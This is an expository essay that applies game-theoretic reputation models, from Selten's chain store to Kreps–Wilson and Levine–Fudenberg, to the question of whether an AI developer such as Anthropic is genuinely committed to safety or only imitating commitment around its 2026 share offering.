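# Imitating a safety-committed AI developer: reputation models, costly signals and when imitation breaks down

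## What are a committed and an opportunistic developer?

A coalition of scientists, lawyers and technologists called Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, "not a safe AI company" in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. At the stock exchange the next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

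Amodei's words cannot settle the question, because the head of a company that cared nothing for safety would have good reason to say the same. Game theorists have studied the general form of this problem since the early 1980s. In their reputation models, a player who gains from being trusted deals repeatedly with others who cannot see its motives. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published the best known of these models, in which a monopolist fights off rivals to look tougher than it is. Much the same mathematics applies to a seller who wants to look honest and to an AI developer that wants to look careful.

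Such a model has two sides. The developer is a company that trains and sells advanced AI models, and it knows how much it cares about safety. The audience is everyone who grants or withholds trust: customers, employees, investors, regulators and the public. They see only part of what the developer does and have to guess at the rest. In an interview that Huamani (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Amodei compared Anthropic to a driver who could go at 200 miles an hour but decides to go at 90 while working out how to drive safely. Outsiders can see that the car is doing 90, but only the driver knows whether it could have done 200, and so whether the driver gave anything up.

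### What trust is worth to a developer

A reputation for safety can attract customers. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and models that appeal to large companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". It can also attract employees, which matters because skilled AI researchers can choose where they work. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI. In September Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the safety practices of both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had until then largely escaped such criticism, most of which had been aimed at OpenAI.

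Investors grant capital. NPR reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share offering and a further $26 billion from a private placement. Nobody can say how much of that money the safety reputation brought in, because the buyers were also getting part of a very fast-growing business. But Anthropic did present that reputation to investors. On the first pages of its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public, it describes its legal form as consistent with a commitment to AI safety. That form is the public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

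In principle, a regulator who trusts a developer can inspect it less often and accept more of its own account of the risks. But *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" as a possible result of its safety stance. The company is also in a legal fight with the US Department of War after refusing to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes the company's warning that this fight could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The same conduct may therefore raise a developer's standing with one part of its audience and lower it with another, a possibility that the simplest reputation models leave out because they have a single audience.

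*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) illustrates the basic problem with a small game. A firm chooses high or low effort, and a customer chooses a customised or a standard product. In the AI case, the firm is the developer, effort means taking safety precautions, and choosing the customised product means trusting the developer with something important. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

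| | Audience trusts | Audience stays guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer skips precautions | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The developer's payoff is one higher if it skips the precautions, whether or not the audience trusts it. An audience that understands this stays guarded, and each side gets 1. If the developer took the precautions and the audience trusted it, the developer would get 2 and the audience 3.

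If the audience believes the developer will take precautions with probability *p*, trusting yields 3*p* on average and staying guarded yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Trust is worthwhile once 3*p* reaches 1 + *p*, at *p* = 1/2. This is the trust threshold, *q*, the lowest probability of precautions at which the audience is willing to trust. The threshold rises with the harm that misplaced trust can do. If a betrayed audience lost 3 instead of ending with 0, the threshold in this game would be 0.8.

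### Types, priors and reputations

A player's type is a fixed, hidden trait that determines what it prefers to do. A committed developer takes the safe action even when breaking trust would be more profitable. An opportunistic developer takes the safe action only while doing so is profitable, and it is an imitator while it behaves like the committed type. Commitment can be rational. Mailath and Samuelson point out that the committed type can be modeled as a player who receives a payoff of 1 for taking its chosen action and 0 for anything else. Such a player has different goals from the opportunist but pursues them just as consistently.

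Dividing developers into committed and opportunistic types is crude. *Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) has no committed type. Every type of player gains something by betraying trust, and the types differ only in how much. Pei finds that even in the best equilibrium, each type earns less than it could if it were able to bind itself publicly in advance. Many real companies probably fall somewhere on this scale and would compromise on safety for a large enough gain. A developer that would do so only for a gain larger than any it actually encounters will always look committed.

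A company is also made up of many people. Anthropic has seven co-founders, each with a stake that NPR values at more than $20 billion; about 5,300 employees, who together hold an estimated $232 billion in equity; and now public shareholders. Its "type" can only be shorthand for the preferences that prevail when these people disagree.

The prior is the probability the audience gives to the developer being committed before seeing anything it does. The developer's reputation is that probability at any later point, updated on what the audience has seen. Theorists usually set the prior low, and Mailath and Samuelson show that even a very small chance of commitment can greatly change the outcome when the firm is patient enough.

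### How conduct changes a reputation

The audience revises its belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior is 10%, committed developers always take a certain precaution, and half of the opportunists take it too. Out of 100 developers, 10 are committed and all 10 take the precaution. Of the 90 opportunists, 45 take it. Someone who sees the precaution is therefore looking at one of 55 developers, of whom 10 are committed:

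P(committed | precaution) = (0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18%

If all 90 opportunists take the precaution along with the 10 committed developers, the audience's probability that a developer who takes it is committed stays at 10%. Even if the precaution was expensive and made everyone safer, it carries no information about type, because both types would have taken it.

Game theorists call it pooling when both types act alike and separating when they act differently. In partial imitation, which lies between the two, the opportunist copies the committed type only with some probability.

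| Pattern | Opportunists taking the precaution | Reputation after the precaution | Reputation after its absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | all | 10% | Bayes' rule gives no answer |
| Partial imitation | half | 18% | 0% |
| Separating | none | 100% | 0% |

The table has a gap because in full pooling nobody skips the precaution, so the formula divides by zero. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, explains that the modeller then has to assume the belief. The natural assumption here is that a developer caught skipping the precaution is an opportunist, since the committed type by definition never skips it.

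Rasmusen also gives a simple example of separation with the same prior. A university knows that 10% of possible applicants love economics and 90% hate it, but cannot tell them apart. A rejected applicant loses 1 for the trouble of applying. An admitted student who loves the subject gains 20, one who hates it loses 10, and the university gains or loses the same amounts. If the university admits everyone who applies, only those who love economics apply, because the others would lose 10 by being admitted. An application therefore raises the probability that someone loves economics from 10% to 100%. The same game also has a pooling equilibrium. If the university assumes that an applicant is an average member of the population, it expects to lose 7 by admitting one (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10), so it rejects everybody and nobody applies. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the players expect of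 each other as well as on the payoffs.

Repeated precautions can build a developer's reputation, but only if opportunists sometimes stop imitating. Suppose each opportunist has an independent 50% chance of imitating each time. Then every observed precaution doubles the odds that the developer is committed, and its reputation rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64%. If the same half of the opportunists take the precaution every time, the audience learns nothing from the second observation and the reputation stays at 18%. The 50% chance is only an assumption to simplify the arithmetic. A real opportunist would decide how often to imitate based on what imitation earns.

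Reputation is the probability that the developer is committed, while the trust threshold applies to the probability that it will behave safely. If the developer's reputation is 10% and opportunists imitate half the time, the probability of safe conduct is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5, or 55%. That is above the threshold of one half in Mailath and Samuelson's game. An audience can therefore be right to trust a developer that it thinks is probably an opportunist, as long as it expects enough imitation.

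### Repeat business without hidden types

A developer may behave well simply because customers would leave if it did not, and this motive can exist even when customers know what kind of developer it is. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) distinguishes trust from reputation. People trust an agent when they expect it "to do something", and the agent has a reputation when they believe it "to be something".

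In Cabral's simplest model of trust, a seller can make a working product by exerting effort that costs *e*. Buyers would pay 1 for a working product and nothing for a broken one, but they must pay before they find out which they have. They keep buying until the product fails, then stop for good. Let δ be the value today of 1 earned in the next period. An honest seller earns 1 − *e* in every period, worth (1 − *e*)/(1 − δ) today, while a cheat earns 1 once. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when δ is at least *e*. With an effort cost of 0.4 and δ of 0.9, honesty is worth 6 and cheating 1. If δ falls to 0.3, honesty is worth about 0.86 and the seller cheats.

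Everyone in this model knows what type the seller is. A seller who has been honest for ten years is no more likely to be honest tomorrow than on its first day, because the threat that keeps it honest has not changed. Mailath and Samuelson likewise point out that, without hidden types in their game, past effort gives customers no reason to expect effort in the future. A developer's safety record is therefore evidence about its character only if the audience was unsure of that character to begin with.

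The two mechanisms also differ in what happens after a failure. In a second version of Cabral's model, even good products sometimes break, with probability α, and buyers respond by staying away for a limited time. Honesty can then survive if δ exceeds *e*/(1 − α), which is 0.5 when *e* = 0.4 and the breakdown rate is 20%. Buyers can end this penalty because the failure taught them nothing new about the seller. When the seller's type is hidden, buyers learn about it from a breach, and they still have that information after a few periods.

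If everyone knows which round is the last, a seller with no hidden type will cheat in that round. Buyers foresee this, so good conduct in the round before gains the seller nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Mailath and Samuelson note that in the finitely repeated version of their game the firm makes low effort in every period. If there is a small chance that the firm is committed, it can build a reputation over a long enough horizon.

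Both forces act on real developers at once. Amodei says that businesses value reliability, which would motivate an opportunistic developer as much as a committed one to take precautions, at least against failures that customers notice.

### Commitment is not competence

The word "committed" describes a developer's preferences, not its ability to identify the safe action or carry it out. Amodei's driver may sincerely have chosen 90 miles an hour for safety on a road where 90 is still too fast. Anthropic tells investors, in a passage that NPR quotes, that it cannot assure them its safeguards "will prove adequate". A committed developer would have to admit this, but lawyers would advise any company to write something similar.

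Some criticism of Anthropic from people who know it well is of this sort. According to The State of AI, Coxon described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving. In the resignation message that Fortune reported, Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also treats caring about safety, running operations well and having an adequate approach to the problem as separate matters, and thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short.

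Harm is therefore weaker evidence of a developer's type than a deliberate breach. Suppose, with invented figures, that a committed developer has a 10% chance of a serious accident in a given year and an opportunist has a 30% chance. If the prior probability that a developer is committed is 10%, an accident lowers it to about 4%, and a year without one raises it only to 12.5%.

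## Why does it pay an opportunistic developer to act like a committed one?

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a retail firm that ought to gain from looking tough, then proved that it never could if everybody reasoned correctly. The same proof applies to a developer that would like to look careful. The reputation models of 1982 answered Selten's puzzle.

### Selten's chain store

A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town one potential competitor decides whether to open a shop, one town after another, and everyone sees all the earlier decisions. If a competitor enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives these payoffs for a single town:

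| | Competitor | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

It seems sensible for the chain to fight early. In *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, Trockel (1986) imagines a chain that starts price wars in the first seven towns and so deters the next nine competitors. It earns 45 in those nine towns alone, compared with 40 from sharing the market in all 20 towns.

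Selten's argument against this starts in the last town. The chain has no later competitor to deter there, and it earns 2 by sharing the market and 0 from a price war, so it shares. Competitor 20 can work this out and enters, whatever happened in the other 19 towns. In town 19, a price war would therefore cost the chain 2 and change nothing in town 20, so the chain shares again and competitor 19 enters. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain never fights.

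Selten called this a paradox because he found deterrence more plausible than his own proof. In the MIT lecture slides *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) asks what entrant 101 should do in a game of 1,000 entrants if the chain has fought the first 100. By Selten's logic, entrant 101 should still enter because the chain won't fight, even though that prediction has been wrong 100 times in a row.

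Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace Selten's result to common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Selten's game, it is common knowledge that the chain does better by sharing the market than by fighting. A price war therefore cannot make entrants suspect that the chain prefers to fight, because under Bayes' rule a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

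Rosenthal had suggested a solution in 1981. Competitors should treat the chain's response as uncertain, and think a price war more likely the less it costs the chain. If competitor 20 is slightly unsure that the chain will tolerate its entry, fighting competitor 19 costs the chain a little less overall, because it may help to keep competitor 20 out. Competitor 19 therefore has more reason to worry than competitor 20, and the doubts grow with each step back towards the first town. But Rosenthal left the size of these doubts to each player's judgement.

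### A small doubt about the incumbent

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) model entrants who are unsure what the incumbent firm wants. The incumbent is probably "weak" and loses by fighting, like Selten's chain store, but there is a small probability that it is "strong" and gains by fighting. The incumbent knows which type it is.

| | Entrant | Weak incumbent | Strong incumbent |
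|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| Entrant enters, incumbent gives way | *b* | 0 | −1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | *b* − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here *a* is greater than 1, and *b* lies between 0 and 1. An entrant that expects a fight with probability *f* earns *b* − *f* on average by entering and 0 by staying out. It stays out once *f* exceeds *b*, so *b* corresponds to the trust threshold.

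A strong incumbent always fights. To find what a weak one does, we number the stages backwards, so that stage 1 is the last, and let *p* be the entrants' current probability that the incumbent is strong. In stage 1 a weak incumbent gives way, so the probability of a fight is *p*, and the entrant stays out if *p* is above *b*.

Suppose *p* is below *b* and someone enters anyway in stage 2. Fighting lowers a weak incumbent's payoff by 1 but could raise it by *a* if it keeps the last entrant out. If weak incumbents always fought here, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight. It would still put the probability of strength below *b* and enter, so the weak incumbent would have lost 1 for nothing. If weak incumbents never fought here, a fight would prove strength, and every weak incumbent would want to give up 1 to gain *a*. So in equilibrium a weak incumbent must fight with some probability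 between 0 and 1.

The opportunistic incumbent fights with the probability that brings its reputation after a fight to exactly *b*. The last entrant is then indifferent and stays out with probability 1/*a*, which makes the expected return on a fight equal to its cost. By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a fight is *p* divided by the total probability of a fight, so the total probability must be *p*/*b*. The stage 2 entrant stays out if *p*/*b* exceeds *b*, that is, if *p* exceeds *b*².

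Repeating the argument gives a threshold of *b*ⁿ with *n* stages left. If *p* is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹, a weak incumbent fights any entrant with certainty. If *p* is lower, it fights with probability

(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) *p* / ((1 − *p*) *b*ⁿ⁻¹)

and a fight raises its reputation to *b*ⁿ⁻¹. Giving way even once reduces its reputation to zero for the rest of the game.

Because *b* is less than 1, the threshold shrinks quickly as the horizon lengthens. Kreps and Wilson trace an example with *b* = 1/2 and a prior of 1/10. Counting back from the final stage, the thresholds are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. With four or more stages left, a reputation of 10% deters entry. With three left, it is too low and the entrant comes in. A weak incumbent then fights with probability 1/3. If it gives way, the last two entrants come in as well. If it fights, its reputation rises to 25%, which equals the threshold for the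 next stage, so the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. In a game of 100 stages, the incumbent would collect *a* in each of the first 97 without fighting.

A smaller prior only makes the final phase longer. If the entrants think there is one chance in a thousand that the incumbent likes to fight, they still stay out while more than ten stages remain. As the game gets longer, the weak incumbent's average payoff per stage approaches *a* for any positive prior, but it is 0 if the prior is zero.

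Kreps and Wilson concede that a reputation that one lapse can destroy is easier to defend, because nobody wants to be the first to lapse. They also have to assume that a fight never makes an incumbent look weaker. Without that assumption, they find an equilibrium in which even a strong incumbent gives way, because the next entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Similarly, an opportunistic developer would have no reason to pay for expensive precautions if its audience were cynical enough to treat them all as publicity and think less of it for taking them.

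### What the others know

Milgrom and Roberts derive much the same behaviour from a different doubt among entrants, who allow a small probability that the incumbent simply follows a rule of always fighting. The paper gives several reasons why sensible people might suspect this, including that the many people in a firm may not decide together as if they had a single payoff to maximise. The suspicion does not have to be correct. An AI developer's audience can likewise wonder whether it is committed even if no committed developer exists.

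In their model, even a very small chance that the incumbent is bound to fight can limit entry. Suppose every entrant could earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as it would from peaceful entry, and earns nothing if the incumbent fights. If entrants think there is about a one in a thousand chance that the incumbent is bound to fight, an incumbent that always fights will face at most 4 entries, however many markets it has. The limit is 9 at one in a million and 14 at one in a billion.

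They also let the cost of fighting vary from one incumbent to another, which removes the randomization from Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium. Each incumbent follows a definite plan, and those that lose most by fighting give way earliest. An entrant who cannot see an incumbent's cost still has to guess what it will do. For AI developers, "an opportunist imitates with probability 78%" can therefore mean that 78% of opportunists imitate, namely those with the least to gain from a breach.

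In this model, a reputation is more valuable when the developer has more chances to use it and less delay between them. So a developer that releases AI models often, to many customers, should have more reason to imitate a committed developer than one that makes a single large sale.

In the most surprising case, everybody knows the incumbent's type. The incumbent faces two possible entrants, one early and one late, in one of three equally likely states, A, B and C. In state A it always fights. In B and C its payoff is -0.2 from fighting, 0 from sharing a market and 1 from having a market to itself. Each entrant gets 0.8 if it stays out, 1 if it enters without a fight and 0 if it enters and the incumbent fights. The early entrant knows the state. The late entrant cannot tell A from B, and the incumbent cannot tell B from C.

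In state C, both entrants know that the incumbent loses by fighting. If the early entrant comes in and the incumbent gives way, the late entrant will enter in both B and C, and the incumbent gets nothing. If the incumbent fights, it loses 0.2, but in state B the late entrant would still think A and B equally likely. The late entrant would then stay out, because entering is worth 0.5 on average and staying out is worth 0.8. The incumbent sees an even chance of being in B and gaining 1, so fighting is worth −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. It would therefore fight, and the early entrant stays out because it can work this out too.

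Nobody in state C is mistaken about the incumbent, but it still fights because it does not know that the late entrant knows the truth about it. An employee who has seen that a developer does not care about safety could likewise expect the company to act carefully for as long as it is unsure how much its customers and regulators know.

Trockel objects that both 1982 solutions change the information in Selten's story, and so leave open what rational players would do in the story as he told it. This objection matters less for AI developers than for theorists of rationality, because developers' motives are certainly not common knowledge. Trockel himself agrees that incomplete information is the more realistic assumption in many markets. Kreps and Wilson raise a more awkward problem for applying the models. They suspect that an analyst could get almost any behaviour out of a long game by choosing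 the right small doubt, and they note that game theory gives no help in choosing it. In the AI case, the result depends on the audience thinking it possible that a developer would always take the safe action.

### A trust game for an AI developer

The incumbent in the chain-store game wants to deter entrants, but a developer wants people to trust it. Suppose each stage is the release of a new model. The audience first decides whether to trust the developer, for example by agreeing to connect the model to its own systems. A trusted developer can then finish its safety tests before release, which is the safe action, or skip them and ship early.

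An opportunistic developer gets 1 if the audience trusts it and it acts safely, 2 if the audience trusts it and it acts unsafely, and 0 if the audience does not trust it. The audience gets 1 if it trusts a developer that acts safely, −1 if it trusts one that acts unsafely, and 0 if it does not trust the developer. It therefore trusts the developer when it thinks safe conduct is at least 50% likely, so *q* = 1/2. The opportunist's payoffs are each 1 less than in Mailath and Samuelson's product game from the previous section. Unlike in that game, the developer does nothing, and reveals nothing, in a stage when the audience does not trust it.

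If everyone knows that the developer is an opportunist, then by Selten's argument the audience never trusts it and both sides get 0. If the audience had trusted it and it had acted safely in all 20 stages, each side would have got 20.

Suppose the audience thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is committed. Kreps and Wilson's method gives the equilibrium, with *q* in place of *b*.

In the last stage, an opportunist breaks trust because its payoff is 2 instead of 1 and there is no later stage in which its reputation would matter. The audience trusts the developer only if its reputation is at least 50%.

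With two stages left, acting safely lowers the opportunist's payoff in the current stage from 2 to 1, but it may earn trust in the last stage, which is worth 2. The opportunist is therefore willing to imitate if the chance of being trusted then is at least one half. For the reasons that applied to the weak incumbent, it must imitate just often enough that acting safely brings its reputation to exactly 50%. The audience is then indifferent and trusts with probability 1/2, which leaves the opportunist indifferent as well. The total probability of safe conduct is *p*/*q*, and the audience trusts when this is at least *q*, which requires a reputation of at least *q*², or 25%.

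The same steps give thresholds of 12.5% with three stages left and 6.25% with four. With four stages left, a reputation of 10% is above the threshold, so the audience trusts with certainty. But the developer will need a reputation of 12.5% in the next stage, so some opportunists must break trust now for the reputation of those that remain to rise.

With five or more stages left, the developer's 10% reputation is already high enough for the next stage, and the developer can keep it by acting safely. With exactly five left, breaking trust gives a payoff of 2 and then nothing. Acting safely gives 1 now and an expected 2 from the remaining four stages, for a total of 3. The gap is wider with more stages left, so the opportunist imitates with certainty.

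The probabilities of imitation follow from the formula for the weak incumbent:

- four stages left: 0.1 × 0.875 / (0.9 × 0.125) ≈ 0.78
- three stages left: 0.125 × 0.75 / (0.875 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43
- two stages left: 0.25 × 0.5 / (0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

| Stages left | Reputation at the start | Reputation needed for trust | Opportunist acts safely | Any developer acts safely | Audience trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
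| 5 or more | 10% | 3.1% or less | 100% | 100% | always |
| 4 | 10% | 6.25% | 78% | 80% | always |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 43% | 50% | half the time |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% | half the time |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | half the time |

The last three rows assume that the audience has trusted the developer up to that point and has never seen a breach.

To illustrate the table, suppose 10 of 100 developers are committed and 90 are opportunists, and assume for now that the audience trusts each one until it breaks trust. All 100 act safely until four stages remain. Then 20 opportunists break trust, leaving 70. With three stages left, another 40 break trust, leaving 30. With two left, 20 more do so, leaving 10. In the last stage, the audience faces 10 committed developers and 10 opportunists, and all 10 opportunists break trust. The survivors' reputation rises from 10% to 50% by the start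 of that stage only because other developers have broken trust.

Over 20 stages, an opportunist earns 18 on average: 1 in each of the first 16 stages and a total of 2 from the last four. If it broke trust at once, it would earn only 2. If it could bind itself by contract to act safely throughout, it would earn 20, so it loses very little by being unable to guarantee its good conduct in advance.

A developer is tested in every stage in which the audience trusts it, whereas an incumbent in the chain-store game is tested only when someone enters, and a good reputation keeps entrants away. In Kreps and Wilson's example, nobody enters with four stages left, so the incumbent's reputation is still 10% in the next stage, when a weak incumbent fights with probability 1/3. A developer in the same position would have been tested. Developers that passed have a reputation of 12.5%, and the opportunists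 among them imitate a committed one with probability 0.43.

To keep its reputation, the opportunist also has to forgo in every stage the extra 1 that a breach would bring, while the weak incumbent collects *a* without giving anything up until the last few stages.

Withholding trust also has more lasting effects here. If the audience withholds trust with three stages left, the developer cannot show how it would have behaved. Its reputation stays at 12.5% while the threshold rises to 25% and then 50%, so it never regains the audience's trust. This happens to committed developers as often as to opportunists. A committed developer that has never misbehaved has a one in eight chance of being trusted in the last stage.

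A developer with a very low starting reputation may never get a chance to prove itself. If the audience initially puts the probability that the developer is committed at one in a thousand, it will begin to trust only if at least ten stages remain. With nine left, it withholds trust from the start, so even a developer that would have behaved perfectly cannot show it.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study this kind of testing in a game between a user and an AI agent. The agent says how confident it is that it can do a task, and the user decides whether to delegate it. The user has to delegate the task to learn whether the agent would succeed, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by saying it is unsure and not getting the task. Similarly, a developer could keep its record clean by staying out of markets where it expects its safeguards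 to fail, which in this respect would also be the right thing to do.

### Patience instead of a last stage

The argument so far has worked backwards from a final stage, but no AI developer knows which of its releases will be the last. Removing that stage creates a different problem, because the game then has many equilibria. Milgrom and Roberts show that in an endless chain-store game, even when the incumbent's type is known, the threat of a fight keeps everyone out in one equilibrium, while in another everyone enters and the incumbent never fights. There are infinitely many more, so the theory predicts very little.

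Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that a small doubt about a player's type narrows the set of possible equilibrium payoffs. Their long-run player faces a series of opponents who each play once. Its Stackelberg strategy is the fixed course of action it would most like to commit to publicly. If the opponents give any positive probability to a type that always plays this strategy, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient player earns at least nearly what it would have earned by committing. This holds whatever other types the opponents think possible, which partly answers Kreps and Wilson's worry about choosing the right doubt.

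The proof, as Wolitzky presents it, is short. In Mailath and Samuelson's product game, the developer would most like to commit to always taking precautions, which would earn it 2 in every period. Suppose an opportunist does exactly that, starting from a reputation of 10%. The audience stays guarded only if it thinks precautions are at most 50% likely. When it then sees precautions, Bayes' rule divides the reputation by that probability, so the reputation at least doubles. Three doublings take it from 10% to 80%, and a fourth would take it past 100%, so the audience can stay guarded in at most three periods.

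In the worst case, these are the first three periods, when the developer pays for precautions and earns 0, and it earns 2 in every period after that. Let δ again be the value today of 1 earned in the next period. The developer's average payoff, weighted towards the present by δ, is then at least 2δ³, which is 1.46 if δ is 0.9 and 1.94 if δ is 0.99. An opportunist can get this much by copying the committed type, so no equilibrium can give it less. If the audience had no doubt about its type, it might get only 1, its payoff when the audience stays guarded.

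When the prior is smaller, the developer must be more patient for the theorem's guarantee to be useful. With a prior of one in a thousand, the reputation can double nine times, and the guaranteed average payoff is 2δ⁹. This is 1.83 if δ is 0.99. If δ is 0.9, it is only 0.77, and the guarantee is useless because the developer would get more than that from an audience that never trusted it.

Levine and Fudenberg note that the result needs modifying when the players do not move at the same time, because different strategies may then look the same from outside. This happens in the trust game above. Suppose the audience never trusts the developer, and an opportunist would break trust if it got the chance. With a reputation of 10%, the audience is right to keep away. The opportunist gains nothing by changing its plans, since it never gets to carry them out. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither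 side can do better by changing its strategy alone, and the developer earns 0 however patient it is. In the product game, the developer can take visible precautions before anyone relies on it, so the theorem holds. A newcomer therefore gains more from conduct that outsiders can observe without first trusting the developer, such as publishing test results before customers depend on a model, than from conduct that only existing customers can see.

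The theorem can also fail when the audience looks ahead. Unlike an opponent who plays only once, a regulator or a large customer has to consider how the developer will respond to its decisions over many years. Wolitzky explains that such a player may suspect a strategy of taking the desired action only until the player responds as hoped, and then turning hostile. Even a long record of good behavior can't rule this out if the audience was on its guard the whole time.

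Even where the reputation result holds, it is about behaviour. Wolitzky points out that a player who always takes the Stackelberg action may never convince others that it is committed, only that it will keep taking that action. An opportunistic developer only needs others to expect the action to continue.

### What the audience gains in the meantime

In the 20-stage trust game, the audience expects to gain 16.6 in total, even though the developer probably does not care about safety. Both types finish their safety tests before release in the first 16 stages, so the audience gains 1 each time. In stage 17 it gains 0.6 on average, from an 80% chance of safe conduct and a 20% chance of a breach. In each of the last three stages its expected gain is 0, because safe conduct and a breach are equally likely.

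By comparison, an audience that could tell the developer's type at the start would trust only committed developers, who make up 10% of the total, and would expect to gain 2.

| Over 20 stages | Audience can see the type | Audience has a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Audience's expected gain | 2 | 16.6 |
| Opportunist's expected payoff | 0 | 18 |
| Stages in which a committed developer can expect to be trusted | 20 | about 17.9 |

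In this game, the audience and the opportunistic developer are both better off when the audience doesn't know the developer's type. The audience benefits because a completed safety test finds the same faults whatever the developer's motive for running it. Only the committed developer is worse off, since the audience would have trusted it to the end if it could have proved its type.

Imitation does not benefit the audience in every setting. In the chain-store game, the incumbent gains by imitating a bully, which keeps competitors out of its markets and protects its monopoly. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition authorities should not dismiss predatory pricing as irrational. An AI developer's audience benefits because the opportunist copies a type the audience would like to deal with, and it benefits only from the conduct it can see.

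The figure of 16.6 also assumes that a breach harms the audience no more than one stage of safe conduct benefits it. Over the whole game, the developer has a 46% chance of breaking the audience's trust at some point, which the audience can tolerate if it loses only 1 per breach. If a breach did nine times as much harm, the audience would need safe conduct to be 90% likely before trusting. With *q* at 0.9, the reputation threshold falls much more slowly as the horizon lengthens, and a reputation of 10% is enough only when at least 22 stages remain. In a game of 20 stages, this audience would never trust the developer, so the opportunist would have no trust to protect and no reason to imitate a committed developer.

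## When does the imitation break down?

An opportunistic developer compares the immediate gain from a breach with the future value of the audience's trust. In the 20-stage trust game, a breach always adds 1 to the developer's payoff. Keeping the audience's trust is worth more than that until the last few stages, so the imitation lasts for at least 16 stages. It can fail much earlier if the developer stops caring about the future, if one stage offers an unusually large gain, or if the audience can no longer punish a breach.

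### The last few stages

In the final phase of the trust game, opportunists begin to break trust. This phase lasts four stages for a developer with a reputation of 10%, and a better reputation shortens it. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give an example in which it lasts only two periods.

A board fills a post five times, for one term each. It can appoint a dull candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it for certain, or an able one, who is worth 1 if they follow the board's preferred policy and 0 if they don't. The board thinks the able candidate has a one-in-three chance of sharing its views. An able candidate with different views gets 3 from holding the post and following their own policy, 2 from holding it and following the board's, and 1 without the post.

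Such a candidate follows the board's policy for three terms. In the fourth they follow it with probability 1/2, and doing so raises the board's belief in them from 1/3 to 1/2. The board then reappoints them with probability 1/2, and if reappointed they follow their own policy in the fifth term. This plan is worth 10 to the candidate, compared with 7 for following their own policy from the start. Salonen and Wiberg conclude that a well-paid post can keep an able radical quiet for a very long time without changing the radical's views. Larger contracts could likewise keep an opportunistic AI developer imitating a safety-committed one without changing its aims.

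The final phase is measured in stages, so its length in months depends on how often the audience tests the developer. Kreps and Wilson show this by dividing each stage of the chain-store game into many shorter ones with proportionally smaller payoffs. The weak incumbent still needs the same number of remaining stages to make its threat believable, so the final phase shrinks towards an instant as the stages get shorter. If each stage is the release of an AI model, a final phase of four stages lasts four years for a developer that releases one model a year and four weeks for one that releases a model every week.

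Developers rarely know which stage will be the last. If every stage has a 10% chance of being the last, a payoff of 1 in the next stage is worth 0.9 on average today, so an uncertain end has the same effect as impatience.

### Impatience

In the chain-store game, a weak incumbent loses 1 now by fighting. Its best outcome in the next stage is that the entrant stays out, which is worth *a* then and δ*a* today, where δ is the value today of 1 in the next stage. Kreps and Wilson find two thresholds for δ.

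- Above 1/*a*, a single deterred entrant pays for the fight. The equilibrium is the same as without discounting, except that entrants who are indifferent stay out with a different probability.
- Below 1/(*a* + 1), even an endless run of deterred entrants is too little. Such a run is worth δ*a*/(1 − δ), which is less than 1. A weak incumbent gives way to the first entrant, so entrants stay out only if they already put the probability that the incumbent is strong above *b*.

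Between the two thresholds, which are 1/2 and 1/3 when *a* is 2, the incumbent needs several quiet stages to make up for the loss from a fight. It still fights early in a long game, but its behaviour near the end is more complicated.

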